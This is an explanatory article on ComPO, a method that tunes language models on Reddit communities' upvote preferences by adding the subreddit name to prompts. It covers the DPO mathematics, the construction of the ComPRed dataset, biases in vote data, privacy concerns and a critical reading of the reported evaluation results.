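# ComPO: training language models on the preferences of online communities

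## What goes wrong when everyone's preferences are pooled?

ComPO (Community Preference Optimization) is a method for training language models on the preferences of online communities. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *COMPO* in October 2024 and presented it at NAACL 2025. The five researchers worked at the Ohio State University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They put the name of a Reddit forum before each training prompt so that the model can learn which community liked which answer. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for an unrelated method, preference alignment via comparison oracles.

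Kumar and colleagues begin by objecting that ordinary training on human feedback merges the votes of very different people and so tunes the model to a hypothetical "average" user. How much harm this does depends on how the training turns votes into behaviour.

### Preference tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. After its initial training on a huge body of text, it can produce both good and bad answers, and developers then have to make the bad ones less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold: a model's training should cover it, but the model should not assert it in half of its answers about it.

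The narrowing usually takes two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good example answers. Preference tuning then trains it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred.

Learning from pairs requires a rule that connects votes to quality. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a number, its reward r, and sets the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

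P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that answer 1 wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Conversely, if a share *a* of the votes goes to answer 1, the gap is ln(a / (1 − a)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Mathematically, the best model under this penalised objective gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the language model's own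 probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained is p, and q is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model. Each ratio therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and the loss falls when the ratio for y⁺ rises relative to the ratio for y⁻. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on each update. The smaller β is, the further p has to move from q to produce a given reward gap. Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.1.

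The loss has a place for the prompt and for both answers. It has none for the voter.

### Two communities, one reward

Suppose communities A and B vote on the same two answers to a prompt. Answer 1 gets 80% of the votes in A and 20% in B, and A supplies 75% of the data. Pooled support for answer 1 is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

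Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the result that perfect DPO training would produce from such a vote. The final odds between the answers equal the reference model's odds multiplied by (a / (1 − a))^(1/β). If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the outcome is as follows.

| Votes used | Support for answer 1 | Reward gap | Ideal odds |
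|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | +1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for answer 1 |
| B alone | 20% | −1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for answer 2 |
| A and B pooled | 65% | +0.62 | about 490 to 1 for answer 1 |

A member of B who asks the pooled model the question gets answer 1 almost every time, although four out of five votes in B were against it.

In this example, pooling decides which answer wins, and the small β turns a modest majority into near-certainty. At a β of 1, the ideal odds would match the vote, 65 to 35. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They show that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the bias comes from the penalty that ties the language model to its reference. Their remedy is a different penalty, under which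 the model gives answers in proportion to the preferences. In a test on Llama 2 7B, it cut the divergence between the language model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But the remedy only corrects the size of the majority's advantage and still pools everyone's preferences. In the example, a perfect version would give answer 1 to everybody 65% of the time, although its support in B is only 20%.

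In practice, training falls far short of the ideal odds. Chen and colleagues tested how often preference-tuned models assign a higher probability to the preferred answer of a pair. On one common dataset, four open models did so for 53% to 54% of pairs after a correction for answer length, and for 40% to 42% without it. The shortfall from the typical ideal value ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. DPO seldom corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. So although the loss pushes towards odds of 490 to 1, that figure is a poor forecast of what a given model will do.

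### Hidden context

The example has only two answers and a clear majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers the general case. It defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model that learns from it. Examples include the voter's identity and the standard the voter had in mind.

One example of the danger is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits most users, but poorer students lose information that their studies may depend on.

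Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. It depends mostly on how often people prefer an answer and little on how much they care. In the Pell Grant case, the grant information has the higher average value across all students but the lower Borda count. They also prove that while the context stays hidden, no algorithm can always recover the average value of the answers, even from unlimited comparisons. The people comparing answers also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do in elections under the Borda rule.

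*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and shows that the winner need not be anyone's favourite. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, but DPO puts medium first because medium wins slightly more than 50% of its comparisons with each of the others. In another example, two answers compete and a third is rarely shown. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with infinite data. Pooling preferences into an "average user" can therefore either favour the majority or produce a compromise that few people want.

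DPO drops the reward model but doesn't avoid this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and adds no "theory of whose preferences count".

There is still a case for pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if disagreement is only noise, of the same kind for every answer. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be the better choice where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would keep such universal limits and personalise within them. The case for pooling therefore depends largely on how much of the disagreement in real data is noise, and how much would disappear if one knew the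 context.

Some of the disagreement in pooled preferences clearly comes from context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained a model that estimates a range of values for each answer and measured how much of the variation the answer itself explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

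Pitis, Xiao and colleagues note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) that annotators choosing between two answers sometimes agree only about 65% of the time. They attribute much of this disagreement to missing information. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor or a patient is asking. To test this, they built more than 20,000 paired examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. A 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 51% of the time without the context, which is about chance, and 86.7% of the time with it. Further training on such data raised the figure to 98.5%. These numbers are a best case, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples and the design made the choice easy once the context was known. A forum's name is also a much vaguer hint than the written criteria in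 these examples.

Pitis and colleagues also split a preference model's error into error in inferring the context and error in predicting the preference given that context. A system that receives the correct context only has to predict the preference.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes other approaches to the problem, including richer forms of feedback than a choice between two answers and algorithms that infer hidden types of voter from the data. Using a record of where each vote came from is simpler, if one exists.

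### Three forms of pluralism

Once a developer stops treating disagreement as noise, a model might handle it in several ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would explain the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions, and for keeping the streets as they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

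Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from the perspective or group it is told to follow. If it were told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it would argue consistently from that priority and could leave out other views. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels also risk stereotyping the people they are supposed to represent, because they ignore the differences among them.

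Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated runs should produce those shares. This suits simulated surveys, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it needs a target population, which a general chatbot does not have.

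Success at one of these does not imply success at another. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group support an option, and a model reverses the two rates. The model still gets the overall rate of 50% right, but it is wrong about both groups. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism.

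### From the prompt to the prompt and the community

Kumar and colleagues change what the model conditions on. An ordinary model learns p(answer | prompt). They began with p(answer | prompt, user), where the user is the person who supplied the preference. The idea comes from recommender systems. A shop or streaming service that showed everyone the same list would serve most customers badly, so these systems learn a separate profile for each user. A common technique, collaborative filtering, matches people with similar tastes. Early versions relied on simple or interpretable features of users and products. Neural networks later did better by learning numerical representations from behaviour, so nobody had to name the tastes involved.

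Users can already write their preferences into a prompt. Kumar and colleagues argue that ComPO is still useful because preferences are often implicit and people cannot always put them into words. Forum members, for example, rarely explain why they voted for a comment.

Collecting enough votes from individual users was beyond an academic budget and would have raised privacy problems. ComPO therefore uses communities instead of users, and trains p(answer | prompt, community) on votes from Reddit. It keeps the form of the DPO loss but adds the forum's name to the prompt wherever x appears. In the example of A and B, the model can now learn a gap of +1.39 after one forum's name and −1.39 after the other, instead of fitting a single gap of +0.62 to everybody.

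## How does ComPO learn from Reddit votes?

A Reddit thread starts with a post in a subreddit, a forum with its own subject, members and norms. Other users comment on the post, reply to each other's comments and vote comments up or down. Kumar and colleagues turn these threads into training data, using the post as the prompt and the comments that respond directly to it as possible answers. They ignore replies to comments and discard usernames.

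### From votes to preference pairs

Vote totals alone are a poor guide to what readers preferred, because older comments have usually had more readers. Kumar and colleagues therefore also look at when each comment appeared. They count one comment as preferred to another only if it came later and still got at least twice as many upvotes. Suppose that three threads each contain a comment from 10:00 and one from 12:00.

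| Votes for the 10:00 comment | Votes for the 12:00 comment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | A pair, with the 12:00 comment preferred |
| 40 | 70 | No pair, because 70 is less than twice 40 |
| 90 | 40 | No pair, because the winner also had a two-hour start |

The timing rule comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a 2023 collection of 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. In the first thread, the later comment won despite having two hours less to collect votes, so longer exposure cannot explain its lead, though it could explain the winning comment's lead in the third thread.

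The twofold threshold also comes from SHP, whose creators suggest it as a training tip but do not apply it to the dataset itself. They tried it on cooking questions, together with a limit of five pairs per post, and the resulting model predicted preferences more accurately wherever the winning comment had less than 3.5 times the other's score. SHP requires every comment to have at least one upvote from another user, but Kumar and colleagues list no such minimum. If their vote counts are Reddit's usual scores, which start at 1, a single vote could create a pair with scores of 2 and 1.

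The rule discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, including those in which readers did like it better. As a result, the first comment in a thread can appear only as a rejected answer, and the last only as a preferred one. If early and late comments differ in other ways, a model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid whatever is typical of early comments, as if the community had voted against it. For example, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of online mental health forums, notes that bots may have written a significant number of the early comments there.

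The rule probably also discards more pairs from some subreddits than from others. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that the effect of a comment's timing on its score varies by subreddit. Where early comments have a large advantage, few later ones can overtake them, so the rule leaves fewer pairs. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) instead controlled for timing by ranking sets of ten comments that users had posted one after another within a short time. This keeps exposure roughly equal and lets an earlier comment win.

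### The ComPRed dataset

Kumar and colleagues released their pairs as ComPRed, short for Community Preferences from Reddit. The threads come from the Reddit part of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Dolma's creators got them in April 2023 through Pushshift, a service that archived Reddit.

Kumar and colleagues chose the subreddits by hand and kept only English posts that a classifier labelled as questions. They removed adult content, pinned posts and comments, and anything with images, links, usernames or the word "Reddit". They also removed comments by the original poster and any edited or deleted comments. Within a pair, neither comment could have more than five times as many sentences as the other. They took at most five pairs from each thread so that a few busy discussions would not dominate. Before making any pairs, they set aside 2.5% of the threads, which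 yielded 18,479 test prompts.

The training data has five domains, each meant to show a different kind of disagreement.

| Domain | Subreddits | Training pairs | Difference between the communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | Demographics, often combined with topics such as parenting or fitness |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | Values, by political leaning, issue, country or politician |
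| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | Income and investment goals |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | Specialisation, from general science to single fields |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | Specialisation and rules for answers |

In history, for example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/history takes similar questions without enforcing such rules. In finance, r/personalfinance gives general advice and r/financialindependence focuses on early retirement. The table has 187 entries, but three subreddits appear in two domains each, so there are 184 different subreddits.

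The domains differ greatly in size. Gender and sexuality supplies 52% of all training pairs and history only 2%. One forum, r/childfree, has 113,874 pairs, about four times as many as the whole history domain. The differences within a domain are just as large. In politics, r/PoliticalDiscussion has 31,876 pairs, while r/Conservative has 2,937, which is 1.2% of the domain's pairs. The smallest forum, r/transsupport, has 53. Each thread supplies at most five pairs, so these come from at least 11 threads but possibly not many more, which is very little evidence about a community's taste.

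ComPRed also differs from the example of communities A and B, which voted on the same two answers. Each Reddit thread belongs to one forum, so different communities normally vote on different questions and comments. Kumar and colleagues accept this and say they want to capture general trends in each forum's preferences. But the data seldom show directly how two communities disagree, so the model has to infer this from separate discussions, where the topics and commenters differ as well as the voters.

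### The training recipe

Kumar and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and trained a separate version for each domain. Each version went through two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the subreddit's name, the post and the preferred comment.
2. In DPO, it trains on the same name and post with both comments. The reference model also sees the name.

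Both stages passed over the data once, and β was 0.1 in every domain. To save memory, Kumar and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices whose shorter dimension is the rank r. Kumar and colleagues set r to 64 and α to 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical size in this model, B and A together have about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each training run took 2 to 36 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so a university laboratory could use the method.

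DPO updated the model after every 32 pairs, which makes about 900 updates for history, 7,600 for politics and 22,100 for gender and sexuality. All of r/Conservative's pairs would fill only 92 of the political updates. But all 63 political forums train the same weights, so the model can learn from the larger ones what a popular political comment generally looks like. The name in front of the prompt is the model's only cue to treat r/Conservative differently.

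ComPO identifies each subreddit by its name, written as ordinary text. Kumar and colleagues considered giving each subreddit a special token, a new vocabulary item reserved for that forum, but decided against it because earlier work on personalisation had found that existing words perform just as well and the vocabulary doesn't have to grow with the number of users. Written descriptions of each forum's norms were another option, but most subreddits in ComPRed have no description, and the existing ones often miss the finer points. Descriptions also list what moderators want, whereas Kumar and colleagues wanted to learn the unstated preferences behind the votes.

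A name has another advantage over a new token, because the model may already have learned associations with it. Llama 2 had probably learned what "conservative" means, and perhaps how people write in r/Conservative, before it was trained on any votes. This should help forums with little data, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the final behaviour comes from the votes and how much from earlier associations.

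### What does an upvote measure?

Kumar and colleagues say they trained their models to write comments that should get many upvotes. An upvote can express agreement, amusement or gratitude, and the Stanford team warns that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one. Votes also depend on what voters see, including other people's votes.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) reported a randomised experiment on how earlier votes affect later ones. It lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site that works much like Reddit. Each comment received an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. An upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. A downvote attracted further downvotes, but other users compensated with extra upvotes, so it had little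 effect on the final rating.

The artificial votes might have caused this herding by changing who voted or by changing what people thought. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains that he and his co-authors followed the same users over time to separate the two causes. They found little sign that the votes drew in different kinds of people, and concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the cause. MIT News reports that the effect also varied by subject, with positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

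On Reddit itself, the results for comments were reversed. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports an experiment that ran from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new comment, randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, and recorded its score four days later. The paper's breakdown by treatment covers 96,486 comments, although its introduction gives 128,316. One downvote lowered the average final score by 37.4%. One upvote did not significantly change the average, although it shifted the distribution of scores somewhat. In a parallel experiment on 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%.

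Glenski and Weninger attribute the contrast to how the sites display comments. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by recency, so an extra vote did not move a comment up or down. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and initially shows only the top 200, so one early downvote can hide a comment in a long thread. Their experiment therefore measured a vote's influence on later voters together with its effect on the comment's visibility. Both experiments are more than ten years old, and Reddit has since changed how it displays votes, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. In both experiments, though, a single arbitrary vote could change a comment's later score.

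Position on the page also matters a great deal. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger used a browser extension to record the clicks and votes of 309 Reddit users for a year. These users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. They voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. That figure does not apply directly to ComPRed, because a comment's text is normally visible next to its voting buttons. A more relevant problem for ComPRed is that people also vote from Reddit's mixed front pages, which show posts from many subreddits, so some of the votes it attributes to a community may come from casual visitors.

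The timing rule removes one of these biases well, the advantage of arriving early. This advantage is larger than exposure time alone would produce. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and vote at random for any comment already there. Early comments did better in the simulation, but their lead on the real site was bigger. The rule accounts for both exposure time and anything else that favours early comments, because the later comment had to overcome all of it.

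Luck can still affect the scores after the later comment appears. If the 12:00 comment gets a few quick upvotes, Reddit moves it up, more people see it, and some of them may upvote it because others did. A stray downvote on the 10:00 comment can have the same result. The number of hours a comment has been up is also only a rough measure of how many people have seen it. If a thread only becomes popular at 12:30, a comment from 10:00 has gained little from its two-hour start.

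The twofold threshold gives some protection against herding. Suppose two comments would each have received 100 votes. An average boost of 25% for one of them, as on the unnamed site, makes the count 125 to 100. A loss of 37.4%, as on Reddit, makes it 100 to about 63. Neither gap is large enough to create a pair. But herding can still push a moderate lead past the threshold. A lead of 85 to 50 is too small to create a pair, but a 25% boost makes it 106 to 50. The effect on some comments is also much larger than average, and the threshold gives almost no protection when vote counts are small. Glenski and Weninger found that most comments never receive any votes.

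A pair in ComPRed is good evidence that the later comment did better in that forum, but weaker evidence that the forum's members would have preferred it if each had voted independently. The Stanford team has the same reservation about SHP. In training, random errors of this kind matter less than systematic ones because they partly average out over thousands of pairs, but they average out much less in a forum with only a few hundred.

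### Consent, deleted comments and access to Reddit data

Reddit does not publish who voted for what, so ComPRed contains no individual's votes. But it does contain people's comments, which can include personal details even without usernames. More than half of the data comes from forums on gender and sexuality, including several where transgender people ask for advice. Kumar and colleagues do not describe getting the commenters' consent. They rely on the archive being public and on its collectors reportedly having followed Reddit's terms. They also warn that linking preferences to named subreddits could let others infer sensitive information about users' beliefs and behaviour.

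The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers its *compred* dataset under ODC-BY, an open licence that permits reuse with attribution. But under the terms that the Stanford team quotes for its own Reddit data, users own their content, and Reddit's permission to copy it is revocable.

Respecting users' deletions is harder than asking for their consent. The filters removed comments that users had already deleted, but people often delete comments later, and those stay in every existing copy of the dataset. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that there might be no way to make a trained model unlearn a preference it learned from such a comment. To remove these comments from the dataset, someone would have to check which comments still exist on Reddit.

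Collecting new Reddit data is becoming difficult. Kumar and colleagues called their source the last licensed public Reddit dataset, because Pushshift had stopped supporting its public service. Reddit's own data interface, or API, remained free for research, but NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a Brazilian research laboratory, found that it returned incomplete results and could not filter posts by date. On September 30, 2026, Reddit announced that it would end public access to the API too. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit would take no new requests for access after October 31, 2026, begin to cut off unregistered users on January 12, 2027, and end public access in March. Only partners with written agreements are exempt.

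*Reddit ends support for RSS feeds* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company wants to protect its data from AI scrapers. Reddit will also soon require people to log in to read much of the site. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert expects this to discourage future contributions, which would affect the communities and those who study them.

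Academics may still be able to study Reddit data through a research programme that Reddit is building with OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes it as a way to analyse Reddit content for non-commercial purposes while protecting users' privacy. A later update, OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports "dozens of researchers" taking part. It is unclear whether they could use the programme to build and publish a successor to ComPRed, since Reddit is trying to prevent public downloads of comments. ComPRed itself is still available, with communities' preferences from April 2023 or earlier.

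## Do the answers fit the communities better?

Kumar and colleagues report that adding the subreddit's name during preference tuning "substantially enhances model performance". They tested this with reward models, GPT-4 as a judge, and human readers. Their main baseline is plain DPO, the same training without the name.

One example in the paper shows the kind of difference the researchers hoped for. A user of r/Conservative asks for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. Plain DPO recommends CNN, the New York Times, the Guardian and the BBC, among others, while ComPO recommends Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News. The researchers chose this example because every human annotator preferred ComPO's answer, so it doesn't show how often giving the model the community's name helps.

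### Predicting which comment won

Before training models to write answers, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict votes. They then took pairs of real comments from held-out threads and counted how often the preferred comment scored higher.

| Domain | Test pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
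| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

Including the community's name helped in every domain, but by 1.2 percentage points at most. The gain in history was about eight pairs, which could easily be chance. The gain in gender and sexuality was about 220 pairs, which is less likely to be chance. Without the name, the models were already 13 to 16 points better than a coin toss, so most of what they learned about votes applied across a whole domain.

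### GPT-4 as the judge

For the main test, Kumar and colleagues generated answers to the held-out prompts and asked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare them. GPT-4 received the subreddit's name, the question and two answers in random order. It had to pick the answer that would get more upvotes there, and could not declare a tie.

The first four numeric columns below give the published win rates. The last column is a consistency check that Kumar and colleagues do not make.

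| Domain | SFT with the name vs SFT without | Plain DPO vs SFT without | ComPO vs SFT without | ComPO vs plain DPO | ComPO vs plain DPO, as implied by the SFT results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.6% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Science | 50.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 50.9% |
| History | 55.2% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 51.8% |
| Politics | 50.4% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
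| Gender and sexuality | 52.2% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 50.5% |

ComPO beat plain DPO in every domain. Adding the community's name to SFT alone made little difference except in history, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that SFT by itself does not personalise a model. But the 55.2% win rate for adding the name in history is as high as ComPO's win rate over plain DPO in gender and sexuality, which they count as a benefit of personalisation.

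The results against SFT suggest a much smaller advantage for ComPO. In finance, ComPO beat SFT without the name 56.97% of the time, and plain DPO beat it 56.06% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of ComPO beating plain DPO should be the ratio of their odds against this shared opponent:

(0.5697 / 0.4303) ÷ (0.5606 / 0.4394) ≈ 1.04

That implies a win rate of 50.9%, but GPT-4 preferred ComPO in 56.7% of the direct comparisons. The same discrepancy appears in every domain. When the shared opponent is SFT with the name included, the implied win rates are even lower, from 49.4% to 50.6%.

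Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, which in finance alone is about three and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation. More plausibly, ComPO's answers are often better than plain DPO's, but only slightly. A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much. If ComPO's answer to a prompt is a little better than plain DPO's, and both are far better than the SFT answer, ComPO wins the direct comparison, but both models get the same result against SFT.

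GPT-4 may also have applied different standards to different pairs. Kumar and colleagues asked it which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, but ended the instructions by telling it to judge "quality and relevance". It may have judged on general quality when one answer was a weak SFT answer, and on fit with the community when the two answers were similar. A third possibility is that they did not run all the comparisons the same way. If either of the first two explanations is right, ComPO's answers do fit better in GPT-4's judgement, but the direct win rates make the improvement look larger than it is.

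### A wrong name, or an obvious one

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the correct subreddit's name with a random one from the same domain and compared the new answers with the originals. The answers with the random name won fewer than half of the comparisons: 41.2% in politics, 43.8% in history, 44.2% in science, 46.1% in gender and sexuality, and 47.8% in finance. Since both answers came from the same trained model, this is the clearest evidence that ComPO uses the name.

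But a wrong subreddit name can make answers worse even if the right one adds little. An answer written for r/dentistry could easily do badly in r/askastronomy because it is off topic. In finance, answers written with the right name beat those written with a random one only 52.2% of the time, while ComPO beat plain DPO 56.7% of the time, so some of ComPO's lead in finance probably comes from something other than the right name.

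Kumar and colleagues suspected that the subreddit's name is redundant when the prompt already reveals the subreddit. To check this, they trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone. It did very well on r/childfree but poorly on r/Conservative. They then used logistic regression to relate the log probability of the correct subreddit to whether GPT-4 preferred ComPO. The coefficient was −0.0234 (p = 0.004), so ComPO won less often when the subreddit was easier to guess.

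The effect is statistically clear but small. Suppose ComPO has a 56% chance of winning on a prompt for which the classifier gives the correct subreddit a probability of 90%. If that probability were 9%, the regression predicts that ComPO's chance would be about 57.3%, and at 0.09% it would still be only about 60%. Predictable prompts therefore explain little of why ComPO still loses roughly 40% or more of its comparisons.

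### What human readers preferred

Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough members of the communities, so they paid Reddit users from the US and UK who resembled each forum's members to judge the answers. Women judged the answers for r/AskWomen, for example, and conservatives judged those for r/Conservative. The study covered eight subreddits and left out science, which would have required expert judges. For each of 239 prompts, three annotators predicted whether ComPO's or plain DPO's answer would get more upvotes.

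ComPO won 46.5% of the 717 judgements, plain DPO won 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, ComPO won 55.6%, close to GPT-4's figures. Annotators who judge the same prompt tend to agree, so these judgements contain less information than 717 independent ones would. With a rough correction for this, ComPO's lead is about two standard errors, which is reasonable but not strong evidence.

The largest difference was in r/Conservative, where ComPO won by 50.6% to 27.6%, but on only 29 prompts. In r/AskWomen it won by 51.1% to 36.7%. The human results for history were mixed, although GPT-4 had given ComPO its highest win rate there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the history dataset or the 7-billion-parameter model may have been too small. That might explain the mixed human results, but not GPT-4's high win rate.

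Many annotators were not members of the communities they judged for. Only 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and 13% used it daily. Newcomers spent five to ten minutes reading posts and checking vote counts before they started. Agreement among annotators was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This figure may somewhat overstate agreement, because when agreement on a batch was very low, Kumar and colleagues recruited more annotators and kept the three who agreed most.

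Some answers were also broken, with at least one annotator flagging gibberish or repetition in 14.2% of ComPO's answers and 18.8% of plain DPO's. If plain DPO's extra broken answers gave ComPO wins in comparisons that would otherwise have been even, they could account for up to about half of ComPO's lead. Producing fewer broken answers is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the answers fit a community better.

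GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators 69.8% of the time, well above chance. But the annotators were also guessing about the votes, and they and GPT-4 may have relied on the same stereotypes of a forum. Kumar and colleagues add that GPT-4 may be less accurate for smaller subreddits because there is less public data about them.

The comparison also lacks an important baseline. ComPO was given the subreddit's name when generating answers, but plain DPO was not. Kumar and colleagues left out baselines with the name because GPT-4 evaluations were expensive and, in early trials, adding the name brought no improvement and sometimes produced disfluent text. Their explanation is plausible for a small model that had not seen such names in its prompts during fine-tuning. But a stronger model might well be able to use the name without further training, which would make training on votes unnecessary.

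### Do prompted models predict real votes?

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on real Reddit votes. Chan Young Park and Yulia Tsvetkov worked on both this study and ComPO. Following the earlier judging method, the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two comments had received more net upvotes. It was right 57.9% of the time on average across 45 subreddits. Step-by-step reasoning did not help (57.8%), and the reasoning model o3-mini did slightly worse (56.3%).

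This casts some doubt on the GPT-4 results for ComPO. If a judge identifies the more popular answer 57.9% of the time and its errors are random, no model can reach a win rate above 57.9%, even if all its answers are better. But ComPO reached 59.7% in politics and 62.3% in history. GPT-4 may judge generated answers more accurately than real comments, especially when some are gibberish. If not, its choices must have depended on something besides likely upvotes. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different material, so this is only a rough check.

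PrefPalette itself is a model that learns from votes which qualities each community likes. It uses 19 attributes, made up of nine aspects of style, such as humour and formality, and ten basic values, such as tradition and security. Training has two stages:

1. Llama 3 405B rewrites real comments at five levels of an attribute while keeping their meaning as constant as possible. A small model learns from these versions to recognise the attribute.
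2. A preference model combines its reading of a post and comment with the signals from all 19 small models. It learns how much weight to give each attribute in each context.

During the second stage, training gradually removes the attribute signals, so the finished model can work without them. The weights also make its predictions easier to interpret. For example, the model gives a high weight to verbosity in r/AskHistorians and to sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance.

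PrefPalette predicted votes with 84.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues describe this as a 46.6% improvement on GPT-4o, which is a relative figure equivalent to 27 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from training on votes. A conventional reward model with about a billion parameters reached 80.9%, and one that also used timing information reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points.

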